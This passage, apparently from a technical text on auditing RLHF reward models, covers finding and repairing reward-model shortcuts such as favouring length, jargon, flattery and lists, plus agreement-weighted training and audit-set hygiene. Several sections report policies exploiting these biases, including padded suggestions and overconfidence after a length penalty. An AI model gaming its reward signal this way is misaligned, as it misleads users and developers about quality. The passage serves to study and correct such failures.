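Once people and experts have confirmed a preference, the auditor can look for shortcuts in the reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, searched for them across a whole dataset. They studied a small public reward model, with 435 million parameters, before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every conversation for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then estimated how much each feature added to the score:

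$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \text{error}$$

Here $f_k(t)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a separate constant for each pair, which removes the effect of the prompt. The weight $\beta_k$ is the feature's imprint. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. By this measure, the model learned mostly what its developers intended.

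After training on the dataset, the reward model still gave the higher score to the rejected response on 26% of the pairs. It had already been wrong on most of these (18% of all pairs) before this training, but it had been right on the rest (8%). If a developer saves a copy of the model before each training stage, the same comparison can show which stage introduced a reversal.

GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the responses on 73% of the pairs. On the rest, its choice matched the human label for 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but for only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. Many of the apparent failures may be label errors, though the two models could also share a bias. HH-RLHF doesn't provide votes from a panel of annotators, so the 26% isn't a reversal rate for consensus preferences.

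An imprint is also only a correlation. If eloquent answers tend to be more accurate, some of the effect the regression attributes to eloquence may come from accuracy. Editing a response without changing its content is a more direct test.

### Testing shortcuts with controlled edits

Bharadwaj and colleagues made such edits for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions shared the model's style. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same public data scored it.

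On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for lists, because people liked lists too. A reward model's preference for a format is therefore a shortcut only if people don't share it on the pair in question.

The 39.4% isn't a reversal rate either, because it can include pairs that people might have called ties. The study used the majority label from three people, and if no majority preferred the exaggerated version, it counted them as not preferring it. A model that scored that version higher was then counted as conflicting with them.

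Bharadwaj and colleagues also found a possible source for some of the shortcuts. In a sample of training pairs where only one response used a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, jargon and the other features predicted the reward models' choices much better than people's, so a mild preference in the training data can become a strong one in the reward model.

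Rewriting a response can change more than the auditor intends, whereas a program can delete formatting exactly. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes edits that remove only the headings, bold type or list markers. Across 18,537 responses, these deletions lowered a reward model's scores by an average of 0.174 standard deviations.

Adding text is riskier because the effect can depend on which text is added. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) tested a reward model on solutions to programming problems with extra comments that didn't affect how the code ran. One set of comments raised the score of correct code by 0.083. A second set, of almost the same length, lowered it by 0.159. If the preferred response in a pair scored 0.05 below the other, adding the first set to it would correct the order, and adding the second would make the gap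 about four times as large. An auditor should therefore try several versions of each edit before attributing a reversal to length or format.

The auditor should also make the same edits to some correctly ranked pairs with similar margins. If harmless edits change the order of those pairs just as often, the ranking is fragile in general and the test hasn't identified a particular shortcut. *reWordBench* (2025), for example, found that rewording or otherwise transforming benchmark examples substantially lowered reward models' accuracy, in many cases to below chance.

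Even a small test can be informative when the effect is strong. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which describes a system that suggests image edits, tested a reward model that predicts clicks by padding ten suggestions with unnecessary words. The model scored the padded version higher all ten times. Training a policy on the model's scores alone increased the average length of a suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters.

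### Reversals that survive the edits

If no edit corrects the order, retraining can show whether the reversal was due to chance, but a few retrained models aren't enough to be sure about every pair. If each model had a 50% chance of reversing a pair, four retrained models would all repeat the original reversal about 6% of the time. Among 41 such pairs, two or three would look persistent by chance.

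For the persistent reversals, the auditor can check how well the training data covered similar prompts. Song and colleagues measure how isolated a prompt is. They list the 15 nearest neighbors of every prompt, count how many of these lists include the prompt in question, divide by 15 and subtract from 1. A prompt that appears on no other prompt's list scores 1. If reversed pairs have much higher scores than correctly ranked ones, missing coverage is a plausible cause.

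This measure uses only the prompts. A dataset could contain thousands of medical questions but no pair of answers that differ only in the dose. The auditor should therefore look for training pairs whose responses differ in the same way, not just pairs on the same topic.

If a reversal persists after the model has trained on many similar pairs with reliable labels, the remaining explanation is a structural limit. The auditor should be slow to conclude this about a large network, because additional, slightly different data might still fix the problem. Small margins and nearly identical features would support a structural explanation, since the failures that Ge and colleagues described have both.

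### Repairing labels and shortcuts

Correcting bad labels helps somewhat. Song and colleagues trained policies from scratch on different versions of HH-RLHF and compared the policies' accuracy on the original test set and on 142 test pairs whose labels the judge had reversed.

| Training data | Original test set | 142 pairs with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors removed | 68.76% | 71.83% |
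| All flagged pairs removed | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Confirmed errors corrected | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The largest gain in the last column, 3.5 percentage points, amounts to only five pairs. In a follow-up, Song and colleagues continued training from a shared checkpoint with five seeds per version, and correcting the errors produced a similar gain of about 3.6 points on these pairs. The improvement therefore seems real, though an LLM judge still supplies the correct answers.

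To correct shortcuts, Bharadwaj and colleagues created training pairs that contradicted them. For example, they added jargon to the rejected response and trained the model to keep preferring the chosen one. This cut disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models hadn't favored either feature more than people did. Nobody had voted on the new training pairs, so the method can teach a model to reject something people like.

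Other researchers have automated parts of this process. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically, and training against the six it found improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. Across five models, this raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The most effective corrections differed between models and datasets, so developers can't assume that a correction for one model will suit another.

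Removing one shortcut can also push a policy toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a Skywork reward model to train a small Llama policy and subtracted points for long responses. The responses became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained the policy without the length penalty.

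They prove that no score computed only on a fixed audit set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers quality. Two repaired reward models can give the same scores to every response in the audit set but different scores to the responses that a trained policy would write. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed included the evidence needed to rule out both failures. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train at least two policies, or to select among their responses, and then checking how correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy change.

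### Training with agreement information

Training only on pairs with high agreement may not reduce reversals. In Gooding and Mansoor's experiment, training on a mix of agreement levels produced a more accurate reward model. The mixed set also led to better summaries from a policy, as measured by word overlap with reference summaries.

The mixed set's model was better at judging relevance but worse at judging factual consistency. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with expert ratings of relevance, compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement model. For factual consistency, its correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the high-agreement model. A developer who cared most about factual errors might therefore prefer the high-agreement set.

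Gooding and Mansoor suggest that reward models can learn superficial patterns from pairs with high agreement. Wang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained on only the 10% of pairs with the largest average margins. Training loss fell quickly, but validation loss rose.

Another approach keeps all the pairs and uses the level of agreement to decide how large the margins should be. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, train a reward model to give pairs with more agreement larger margins than pairs with less. For one pair with high agreement and margin $m_1$, and one with low agreement and margin $m_2$, the loss is

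$$-\log\frac{e^{m_1}}{e^{m_1}+e^{m_2}+1} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{m_2}}{e^{m_2}+1}$$

The first term falls as $m_1$ grows relative to both $m_2$ and zero. The second term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the other pair. When both margins are zero, the loss pushes up the high-agreement pair's margin four times as strongly as the low-agreement pair's, whereas ordinary training on majority labels would push both equally. This should help keep disputed pairs from overriding unanimous preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce them.

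On MultiPref, this method scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, averaged over 30 seeds. It matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement between annotators was more useful than their stated preference strength, which gave a gain of only 0.6 points that could be due to chance. Response times didn't help.

Neither study measured reversals. Training on mixed agreement could increase reversals while improving accuracy, because it gives disputed pairs more influence. Both studies had data with several votes on some pairs, so a follow-up could report accuracy on the unanimous pairs separately.

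If the cause is structural, different training data may not be enough, and the developer may need a rule that enforces unanimous preferences directly, such as Leximax Copeland or the linear programs of Nasipuri and colleagues.

### Keeping the audit set out of training

However the developer repairs the model, they must not train it on the audit set. Suppose an audit finds 60 reversals in 1,000 consensus pairs, and the developer adds those 60 pairs to the training data. The model may memorize them and score perfectly on the next audit with the same pairs, while still reversing 6% of new consensus pairs.

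Using the audit set to choose between repairs causes a milder version of the same problem. If a developer tries 20 repairs that all leave the true rate at 6%, and their errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 4.6% on 1,000 pairs. The developer should use the reversals only to decide what kinds of new training pairs to collect, and then measure the repaired model on consensus pairs that were not used for diagnosis, training or choosing the repair.
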